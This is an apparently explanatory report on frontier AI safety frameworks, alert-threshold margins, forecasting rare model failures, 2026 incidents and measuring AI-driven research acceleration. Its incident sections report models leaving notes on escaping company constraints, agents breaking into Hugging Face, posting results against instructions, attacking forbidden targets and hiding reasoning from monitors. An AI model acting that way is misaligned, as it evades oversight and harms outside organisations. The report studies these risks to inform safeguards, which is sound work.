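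Under its former policy, Anthropic repeated its full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months' worth of improvements from further training and elicitation. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a developer that doubles its computing power and makes training twice as efficient has quadrupled its effective compute. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gave the equivalent triggers as a twofold rise for OpenAI and a sixfold rise for Google DeepMind, though by then OpenAI's framework based its testing rules on kinds of deployment, such as the external release of a frontier model. Under these triggers, if effective compute grew tenfold a year, the three companies would have to retest about every 3.6 months (OpenAI), 7.2 months (Anthropic) and 9.3 months (Google DeepMind).

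A compute trigger alone would miss gains that need little extra compute, and the six-month clause in Anthropic's policy partly made up for this. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one built around published risk reports and safety roadmaps. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the new policy has no danger threshold for hacking. The old policy had put off setting one, and the new policy dropped the category, although Anthropic still tests for hacking ability.

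### The current form of OpenAI's framework

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross the High or Critical threshold, even before a formal finding. Both levels date from April 2025. If a model reaches Critical before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards for that level, the framework requires the company to halt further development.

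OpenAI defines the Critical level for AI that improves AI with a leading and a lagging indicator, either of which is enough. The leading indicator is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to wait for months of accelerated progress before it acts, provided that it can recognise an agent that surpasses human scientists.

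The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists alongside this document, has three tiers for hacking and for biology, and the upper two closely match High and Critical. OpenAI also promises "appropriate safety margins" in it but does not give their size. Its example is treating a model as past a threshold when tests cannot rule that out. This gives the company some protection, but only once tests can no longer rule out the danger, and an alert level should go off earlier.

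In August 2026, while rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it needed an approach broader than the current version. OpenAI was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would do this with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the level of risk. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases, but OpenAI considers them an aspiration for AI for now. On 30 November, the company also proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. As in Pachocki's essay, the thresholds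 would be based on perplexity and other measurements.

Once a model succeeds at every proxy test, who has to prove what depends on the rule in use. A danger threshold lets work continue until someone finds enough evidence of danger, whereas a safety case requirement stops work until the developer has enough evidence of safety. If no dangerous capability has been confirmed, work on the model could continue under the threshold but have to stop under the safety case requirement.

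### How large a safety margin should be

A company can calculate how far below the danger threshold to put its alert level. It needs four lengths of time, in months:

- $I$, the interval between tests
- $A$, the time to analyse a test
- $R$, the time to respond by putting safeguards in place
- $T$, the doubling time of the ability that the test measures

In the worst case, the company's models cross the alert level just after a test. It takes $I$ months for the next test to come round, $A$ months to get the result and $R$ months to put the safeguards in place. Meanwhile, the models' ability doubles $(I+A+R)/T$ times. If the safeguards are to be ready before the models reach the danger threshold, the two levels must be at least this far apart:

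$$\frac{\text{danger threshold}}{\text{alert level}} = 2^{(I+A+R)/T}$$

Suppose a company tests every three months, takes one month to analyse the results and needs four months to respond. If its models' ability doubles every four months, it will double twice in those eight months, so the alert level has to be a quarter of the danger threshold. If the danger threshold is a time horizon of 160 hours, the alert level would be 40 hours.

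The table gives the required factor for three doubling times. The first column lists, in order, the months between tests, the months for analysis and the months for response.

| Interval + analysis + response | T = 3 months | T = 4 months | T = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 1 + 4 | 6.3 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 1 + 1 + 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 + 1 + 1 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 + 1 + 12 | 40 | 16 | 4.9 |

Saving a month on safeguards helps as much as testing a month sooner, because only the total number of months matters. Some safeguards take a year or more, such as security that can keep out a foreign intelligence service. At a doubling time of three months, the alert level for these would have to be a fortieth of the danger threshold. Almost any useful model would reach that level, so a company might as well start the work without waiting for a test.

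A company can also shrink the margin by promising to stop making its models more capable as soon as it gets an alert. The margin then only has to cover the interval between tests and the time for analysis, which lowers the factor in the worked example from 4 to 2. An alert threshold that covers only the time until the next test, as in Google DeepMind's original definition, would need a factor of 1.7, but that would be enough only if analysis and response took no time or the company's safeguards were already in place.

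Guessing the doubling time wrong causes problems in either direction. Suppose a company plans for seven months and chooses a factor of 2.2, but the true doubling time is three months. Its models go from the alert level to the danger threshold in 3.4 months, while the alert can take up to four months to reach the company, so the warning may arrive after the models have crossed the threshold. If the company instead plans for three months and the truth is seven, its models spend almost 19 months between the two levels. The company then pays for safeguards long before it needs them, and its staff may stop taking the alert seriously.

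### What the formula leaves out

The formula only works on a scale where doubling is meaningful, such as a time horizon. It doesn't work on a question set's percentage score, because a score of 80% cannot double. A company can sometimes convert the margin into a success rate, using METR's curve with $\beta$ set to 1. Suppose the danger threshold is a 50% success rate on 160-hour tasks. With a safety factor of 4, the alert comes at a 40-hour horizon, where a model succeeds at 20% of those tasks, so 20% would be the alert level for a test made up entirely of them. The alert level would be 31% for a factor of 2.2 and 14% for a factor of 6.3.

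The test also has to be reliable at the alert level. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used until this autumn, and the 40-hour alert level is well above that. A company relying on that set would have had to put its alert level at 16 hours, a tenth of the danger threshold. At a doubling time of four months, the alert would come 13 months before the danger threshold is reached, about five months earlier than the formula requires.

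The formula also assumes that the testers measured the model's full ability. According to Phuong, a few weeks of elicitation work at Google DeepMind raised the scores by roughly another 30%. If an attacker could get a time horizon out of the model twice as long as the testers did, the company would have to double the margin from a factor of 4 to 8.

Sudden jumps in capability are harder to allow for. OpenAI's models went from never breaking into the Zero Energy network to always succeeding within eight weeks, so an alert level of 20% success on that network would have given no warning. A company can reduce this risk by using many tests of different difficulty, since a model is less likely to jump past all of them at once. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report to a project's leaders and those that trigger a pause. She would set the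 reporting thresholds very conservatively until the science of testing improves.

### Attempts to define the thresholds better

A safety margin is only as reliable as the danger threshold it is measured from, and companies' thresholds are often vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would have scored 54%.

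Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it is willing to accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Stelling and colleagues want each company to state its tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm, then derive pairs of measurable conditions from it. If a test score reached one level, the safeguards would have to reach a corresponding level. They also think thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly.

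These grades measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than its framework commits it to. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are also likely when AI companies are compared with industries that have had decades to develop their rules. That is a weaker explanation for the 54% figure, because every practice behind it was already in some AI company's framework. The ranking is out of date because Anthropic has since replaced the policy that came first.

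Anterola and colleagues tried to put the companies' thresholds on a common scale. They found that OpenAI's High level for hacking and Google DeepMind's critical level describe roughly the same harm. OpenAI's level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold first. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic had an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level for hacking.

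Their common unit is expected harm per year. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts ($N$), the chance that an attempt succeeds ($P$) and the average harm of a success ($h$). The harm that AI adds is the difference between the totals with and without it:

$$\Delta H = N_{\text{AI}}P_{\text{AI}}h_{\text{AI}} - N_0P_0h_0$$

If a hypothetical kind of attack is attempted 100,000 times a year, succeeds 2% of the time and does $1 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $2 billion a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 150,000 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $4.5 billion, so the model adds $2.5 billion. Anterola and colleagues also multiply the added harm by a factor for how widely the model is available, which is 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower for vetted customers and possibly higher for published weights. With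 a factor of 0.2 for vetted customers, the added harm here would be $0.5 billion. A company could then justify a limited release of a model that would be too dangerous to release to everyone.

The difficulty is getting real numbers. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. People reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. For the success rate, they draw on tests in which models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. They call this the best public proxy available, but not a direct estimate of how often real criminals would succeed. They chose many of the other values themselves, as illustrations. Their method shows where in the calculation the gap between proxy and danger is, so that someone can replace a guess with a measurement, but it doesn't remove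 the gap.

For biology, they concluded that there is too little evidence to support any number. Laboratory trials could estimate one missing quantity, the change in a novice's chance of success. But a range as wide as 0.74 to 2.62 for a single task would mean that estimates of the added harm could fall anywhere from below zero to very large.

For automated AI research, they propose measuring the rate of AI progress instead of estimating harm. They would establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. Such a threshold is compatible with all three leading companies' definitions, and an auditor could check it from outside. But it is a lagging indicator, so a company using it would still need an earlier alert level, perhaps based on how much of its research its own models already do.

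## Signals from internal use and from incidents

A company that uses a new model internally learns things it could not have learned from any proxy test. It sees how much of its own research the model can do, and what goes wrong when many copies run all day with real tools.

Real use can reveal failures that tests miss, partly because there is so much more of it. Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 test tasks and nothing dangerous happens. If the model fails at a rate of $p$ per task, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.3%. If people then use the model 10 million times, a rate just under 0.3% would produce almost 30,000 failures. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10 million, the company would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

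AI companies' internal use of their own models is growing fast. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI raised the share of its computing power that goes to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. If use grows a hundredfold while the failure rate halves, the number of failures grows fiftyfold.

Ordinary work also puts a model in situations that no test designer thought of, and gives it less reason to think it is being tested. Reuters found that a model in use inside OpenAI had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. A tester would have had to think of that behaviour before looking for it.

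### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures at the scale of real use from a few hundred test queries. Most tests record only whether a model misbehaved, but they measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. If the model refuses a query 9,999 times out of 10,000, a tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal, but the elicitation probability is 0.01%. Testers can estimate this probability by asking many times. For one specific harmful answer, they can also calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

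The forecaster measures the elicitation probability $p$ of every query in the sample and converts it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Only the highest scores matter, because most of the danger comes from a few queries. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, suggests that these scores often follow a simple pattern. If one query in $n$ has a score above $\psi_n$, then for large $n$

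$$\log\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b.$$

The forecaster fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extends the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

In an invented sample of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, between these two groups. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, so the worst query in 10,000 would elicit the behavior about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who asked each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

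Small probabilities also add up across many queries. If 10 million people each send a query with a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one of them gets one is over 99.99%, although no single query looks like a problem.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the typical error, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by several orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores follow a bell curve, had a typical error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with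 34% for the new method. The difference in underestimates is probably more important for safety decisions, since an underestimate gives false reassurance.

The method had a smaller advantage over the simpler one when forecasting misaligned actions. Jones and colleagues used 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) and multiple-choice questions in which the model could seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. In cases where no prompt in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, the method's forecasts of the worst prompt's effect were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

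The largest deployment Jones and colleagues simulated was a thousand times the size of the sample, while real models answer billions of queries. They also drew test queries and later queries from the same source, which would not match a criminal who changes tactics after each refusal. The method is harder to apply to agents, because running an agent for hours, thousands of times over, costs far more than asking a chatbot thousands of questions, and a long break-in has no single harmful sentence whose probability a tester could calculate. It is therefore better suited to leaks of dangerous information than to the incidents of 2026, nearly all of which involved agents. Jones and colleagues also suggest applying the method to live traffic, where the highest elicitation probability so far would indicate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk.

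### Incidents as late and early evidence

An incident can prove that a model has a capability, because the model has used it on a real target, but by then it is too late to prevent the harm. The table lists three cases from 2026. "By" before a date means the event happened no later than that date.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Public disclosure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | Breaches of all three; one model's malicious software ran on 15 systems |
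| Unreleased OpenAI model and GitHub | By mid-May | By July | July, by OpenAI | Test results that OpenAI wanted kept private became public |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; later in July, by OpenAI | Break-in to another company's database |

The earliest of the Anthropic breaches became public 13 to 17 weeks after it happened, based on dates in Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the GitHub case, which Transformer covers, at least ten weeks after it happened. The Hugging Face attack became public within five days, but only because the victim announced it. OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

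All three cases happened during internal use or testing, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had removed the models' safeguards for a hacking evaluation. The incidents therefore don't show how often a customer's copy of a model would do the same. Companies usually test a model before exposing the world to it, but these incidents show that the test itself can expose outsiders.

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the attack began, so the incident came too late to affect that launch, but it was early evidence about the next model, GPT-6 Astra. Eighteen days after OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible, it warned that Astra might have reached the Critical level. AISI's announcement that Astra could break into the Zero Energy network came 134 days after that realisation.

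GPT-5.6 Sol never got into Zero Energy. Someone who saw only that result might have thought the model incapable of serious break-ins, although it had taken part in one. The targets and the number of attempts differed. METR's independent investigation of the Hugging Face case, published on 26 August according to its *Featured Research* page, found that some 700 of about 1,200 agents had joined the attack, whereas AISI's results for each Astra model rest on about a dozen finished runs.

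An incident is better evidence about the next model when it reflects an ability rather than an inclination. Abilities usually carry over, since developers rarely release a successor that is worse at hacking, but inclinations can strengthen or weaken with further training. In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked forbidden targets more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did, so OpenAI could not have assumed that its next model would be better behaved.

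A rising number of incidents is harder to interpret, because it may reflect better monitoring. Suppose a company's models misbehave 100 times in one quarter and its monitors catch 20% of the cases. In the next quarter the models misbehave only 80 times, but improved monitors catch 50% of the cases, so recorded incidents rise from 20 to 40. A company that stopped monitoring would record the fewest incidents. To distinguish better detection from worse behaviour, a company could run its new monitor on old logs. It could also report incidents per million agent-hours instead of a total. Counts of severe incidents with outside victims depend less on monitoring, because the victims may notice them anyway, as Hugging Face did.

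### The speed of AI research as an indicator

Internal use can also provide a warning even when nothing goes wrong. If AI models are speeding up AI research, every other dangerous capability may arrive sooner than expected from past trends. Anthropic has published more about this than its rivals have, but its figures seem to contradict each other.

In September, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its model Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In the same month, the company found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast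 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR had unusual access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

The figures are compatible because they measure different things.

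| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R&D Automation Index | Work that Claude leads, as a share of all AI research and development | Under 1% in February, 26% in August |
| Anthropic's September finding | Speed of progress with AI's help and without it | No sustained doubling |
| METR's estimate | Growth in ability from all causes, now and before October 2025 | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
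| Merged code | Code added per day, now and in 2021–2024 | 8 times in the second quarter |
| Staff polls | A person's own output with AI and without it | About 12 times in October |

The share of work that Claude leads does not measure how much faster research goes. Suppose research consists of steps that must be done in sequence, and the 26% that Claude leads take no time at all. The other 74% still take people as long as before, so research goes only 1.35 times as fast. But if Claude also makes people 1.5 times as fast at their own part, research goes 2.03 times as fast. Help with work that people still lead can therefore contribute as much as the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from such help.

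METR's estimate also includes causes other than AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI explains 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast, which is below Anthropic's threshold. At the top of METR's plausible range, the same calculation gives 2.6, which is well above the threshold. So METR's report leaves a fair chance that Anthropic's September finding was wrong or soon became outdated, though it doesn't refute the finding.

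### How solid the twofold estimate is

METR's best public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's ability index. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

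The index could mislead in other ways too. According to Infobae, METR cautions that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, ordinary progress afterwards would look like acceleration.

The result depends heavily on models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. Kinniment and colleagues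 tested only public models for METR's November update, so anyone relying on such tests would see the change months after Anthropic did.

METR also looked for obstacles that might slow progress over the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and found no strong evidence of any. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even so, this may be the most useful part of the assessment for a planner, because it bears on whether progress will be faster still in the coming year, while the twofold estimate describes the past year.

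### Why staff report much larger gains

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said they were twelve times as productive, yet the company's models improve only twice as fast. The mismatch is partly due to how unreliable the polls are. The answers took little effort to give, and Infobae reports that METR considered them very weak evidence. A few months earlier, when employees were using Claude Mythos 5, they gave a figure about half as large.

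Outside researchers had made similar objections to earlier surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the question it had put to staff, how long they had spent answering, and what the company believed the true speed-up to be. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR cited the small sample, the framing, the coarse answer options, and its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

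Even an accurate answer about one person's work would not measure how fast the whole company works. An engineer who writes code twelve times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish, and may spend some of the time saved on projects that weren't worth doing before.

Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports but creates others. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In all of the several standard economic models he used, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that the code was no wordier than before and that each line was just as useful. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

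A simple calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a researcher's output is proportional to $C^{1/3}R^{2/3}$, where $C$ is the amount of code and $R$ is everything else. Eight times as much code then doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. If half of the new code is padding, useful code increases only fourfold and output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

Trends in these measures are more useful than their levels. A poll that always exaggerates by the same factor would still show when productivity doubled, provided that the company asked the same group the same question each time. The Automation Index has a similar weakness because Anthropic uses its own models to rate the work. A new model might classify the same task differently, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

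### When a threshold falls inside the error bars

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the estimate in the private version as less certain. The central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but still considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

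No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2 when the plausible range is 1.3 to 3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published that opinion 113 days after 15 July, by which time Anthropic had trained at least two more models. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading of her colleagues' assessment, Anthropic had passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic declared the threshold met later in November.

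METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which implied that the condition for stronger safeguards had not been met. "Roughly two" would have made it clear that nobody could be sure.

### Evidence that companies control

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and to say which conclusions depended on the removed evidence. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said openly that the public risk report understated the acceleration overall.

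Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worries METR. This argument has some force for the methods behind the acceleration, but less for figures such as the central estimate of the speed-up, because a competitor would learn little from them about how to achieve it.

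Companies also choose when to publish bad news. Transformer points out that OpenAI celebrated an unreleased model's mathematical results about two months before it disclosed that the same model had posted test results to GitHub against instructions. Someone following OpenAI's announcements in May would have learned about the model's capabilities but not its behavior. OpenAI had taken the model out of use in the meantime and disclosed the episode voluntarily. Existing state laws seemingly would not have required a report even on the Hugging Face attack.

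The other way such information gets out is through employees. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November), cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are.

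The article names none of these sources, so readers can't judge what each of them had seen. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist, so two dozen warnings are poor evidence of what the typical employee thinks. But some of the specific claims have support elsewhere. Anthropic's published scores confirm that it has unreleased models more capable than the ones it sells. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for monitors. Kaplan has acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5.1 has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models, which is consistent with this claim but doesn't show that the model deceives anyone.

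Neither company denied the account in its replies to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. A warning from staff can't establish that a model has crossed a danger threshold, but a board or a regulator can use it to decide which internal records to ask for.

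## How sure to be before acting

Staff concerns, a rising trend or a high score on a proxy test can be evidence that a model is dangerous without proving it. Anyone who wants to act before a confirmed result has to decide how probable the danger must be. The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm and a miss would each do.

In the simplest case, a company makes a single choice and expects no further information. Safeguards cost $C$, and they prevent a loss of $L$ if the model is dangerous. If the probability of danger is $p$, the safeguards prevent an expected loss of $pL$, so the company should adopt them when

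$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If the safeguards cost 6 and the loss is 100 in the same units, the company should act whenever the probability of danger is above 6%. Waiting until danger is more likely than not makes sense only if the safeguards cost at least half as much as the loss.

When advisers disagree, this rule uses the average of their estimates, so the company should sometimes act even when most advisers would vote against it. Suppose five advisers put the probability at 2%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40%. The average is 10.4%, so the company should act, although four of the five estimates are below 6%. The company could discount the fifth adviser's estimate, but it would need a better reason than that the others disagree.

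How sure a company needs to be also depends on whose losses it counts. The company pays for its own safeguards, while outsiders would bear most of the harm from a cyberattack or an epidemic. If it counts only a tenth of the loss, the probability of danger it needs before acting rises from 6% to 60%. A regulator that counts the full loss could therefore agree with the company about the evidence and still disagree about whether to act.

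### Waiting for a test

Now suppose that a test will settle the matter after a delay of $d$ years. The company can wait for the result, or it can impose provisional safeguards and lift them if the test clears the model. The numbers in this illustration are invented:

- A dangerous, unguarded model causes a loss of $L = 100$ a year.
- Safeguards cost $C = 6$ a year and stop all of the loss.
- Imposing them has a one-off cost of $F = 1$, for instance for engineering work and cancelled contracts.
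- The test never makes a mistake.

Provisional safeguards cost $F + Cd$ by the time the result arrives, whether or not the model is dangerous. Waiting costs nothing if the model is harmless. If it is dangerous, the company loses $Ld$ during the delay and then has to pay $F$ anyway. From that point on, both courses cost the same. Provisional safeguards are therefore better when $F + Cd$ is less than $p(F + Ld)$, or

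$$p > \frac{F + Cd}{F + Ld}.$$

In the table, the cost of a false alarm is what the company spends on guarding a harmless model until the test result arrives. If the model is dangerous, the cost of a miss is how much more the company loses by waiting than by acting.

| Delay | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5 | 7.8 | 16% |
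| 3 months | 2.5 | 23.5 | 9.6% |
| 6 months | 4 | 47 | 7.8% |
| 12 months | 7 | 94 | 6.9% |

A longer delay lowers the bar because the company pays the cost $F$ only once, however long the safeguards stay in place. $F$ makes up two thirds of the cost of a false alarm with a one-month delay, but only a seventh with a twelve-month delay. As the delay grows, the bar approaches $C/L$, or 6%. If the result were due tomorrow, almost no probability would be high enough to justify paying $F$ today.

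Without $F$, the delay cancels out, because $Cd/Ld$ equals $C/L$ for any $d$. Each day of safeguards is then a separate bet at the same odds, and the company can stop whenever it likes. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* makes a similar point about capital, that uncertainty doesn't affect the timing of an investment the investor can freely reverse.

A company can therefore lower its bar for acting by building safeguards before it needs them. If this cuts the cost of switching them on from 1 to 0.1, the bar for a one-month delay drops from 16% to 7%. Once the company has paid $F$, it should keep the safeguards on as long as the probability stays above 6%, even if the test is overdue.

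### Imperfect tests, partial safeguards and lasting losses

A test that sometimes misses danger barely changes the threshold for provisional action, because its mistakes come only after the delay. The weak tests in Bova and colleagues' example missed 41% of dangerous systems. With a three-month delay, a test like that raises the threshold only from 9.6% to 9.8%.

The decision to lift the safeguards changes much more. Suppose the company initially puts the chance of danger at 20% and the test then finds nothing. If the test misses 41% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, the chance of danger is still 9.3%, so the company should keep the safeguards. A clean result would justify lifting them only if the initial chance were below about 13.5%. A promise to lift safeguards after a clean result is therefore safe only if the test misses few enough dangerous models for that result to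 make danger sufficiently unlikely.

The company should be more certain before it pays for safeguards that stop only part of the loss. If they stop half of it, the three-month bar rises from 9.6% to 18.5%, because the rule compares the cost of a measure with the loss it prevents. The remaining danger is an argument for a stronger measure, which needs its own comparison.

Losses may also grow while the company waits, for example because more people get access or attackers learn to use the model. If the loss runs at 100 a year for three months and 200 a year for the next three, the total loss over a six-month wait is 75 instead of 50, and the bar falls from 7.8% to 5.3%. That is below $C/L$, the lower limit on the bar in the original formula.

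Irreversible losses lower the bar for acting the most. Suppose that during a three-month delay, a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,000, perhaps because thieves copy its weights. This adds 100 to the expected loss, and the bar drops to 2%. Security against theft can therefore be justified at a probability too low to justify restricting customers.

All these results depend on $L$, which is usually the least certain number. For a three-month delay, the bar is 1% if the yearly loss is 1,000 and 71% if it is 10. People who disagree about when to act may really disagree about how bad the harm would be, which more testing of the model won't settle. With a large enough $L$, the rule would require safeguards for almost any model, so it would no longer help anyone choose between models.

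### The value of keeping options open

In the 1970s, economists studied how irreversibility should affect choices about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that a planner who expects to learn more later should give extra weight to the option that leaves other choices open. The OECD describes this extra weight, the quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

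Suppose a planner can dam a valley that nobody could ever restore. The dam is worth 10 if the planner builds it now. The intact valley has a 40% chance of being worth 20 and a 60% chance of being worth nothing, so its expected value is 8. A planner who has to decide today should build. But suppose a study will reveal the valley's worth within a year, and waiting lowers the value of the dam to 9. The planner can then keep the valley if it turns out to be valuable and build the dam if it doesn't, which is worth $0.4 \times 20 + 0.6 \times 9 = 13.4$. Without the study, waiting would be worth at most 9, so the chance to learn adds 4.4 and makes waiting better than building now.

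A company that withholds a model's weights can still publish them next year, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published them. So if it expects a better test within months, it should publish now only if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms by some margin.

The same reasoning can favour waiting to regulate. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too, for example when firms buy equipment that has only one use. In the worked illustration, $F$ is the part of acting that nobody can undo, and it's why the bar is above 6%. A law can have a large $F$ because firms reorganise around it, officials build careers on enforcing it, and repeal needs a new majority. Bengio and colleagues warned that governments may entrench measures that don't work. A legislature can reduce the problem by giving a law an expiry date, so that keeping it takes a new decision.

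Publishing a model's weights is harder to reverse than passing a law, because a government can repeal a bad law, though perhaps slowly, while nobody can delete a file from thousands of strangers' computers. But the harm a mistake would do matters too. Publishing the weights of a weak model is permanent but probably harmless, whereas a badly designed licensing law could do a great deal of harm in the years before its repeal.

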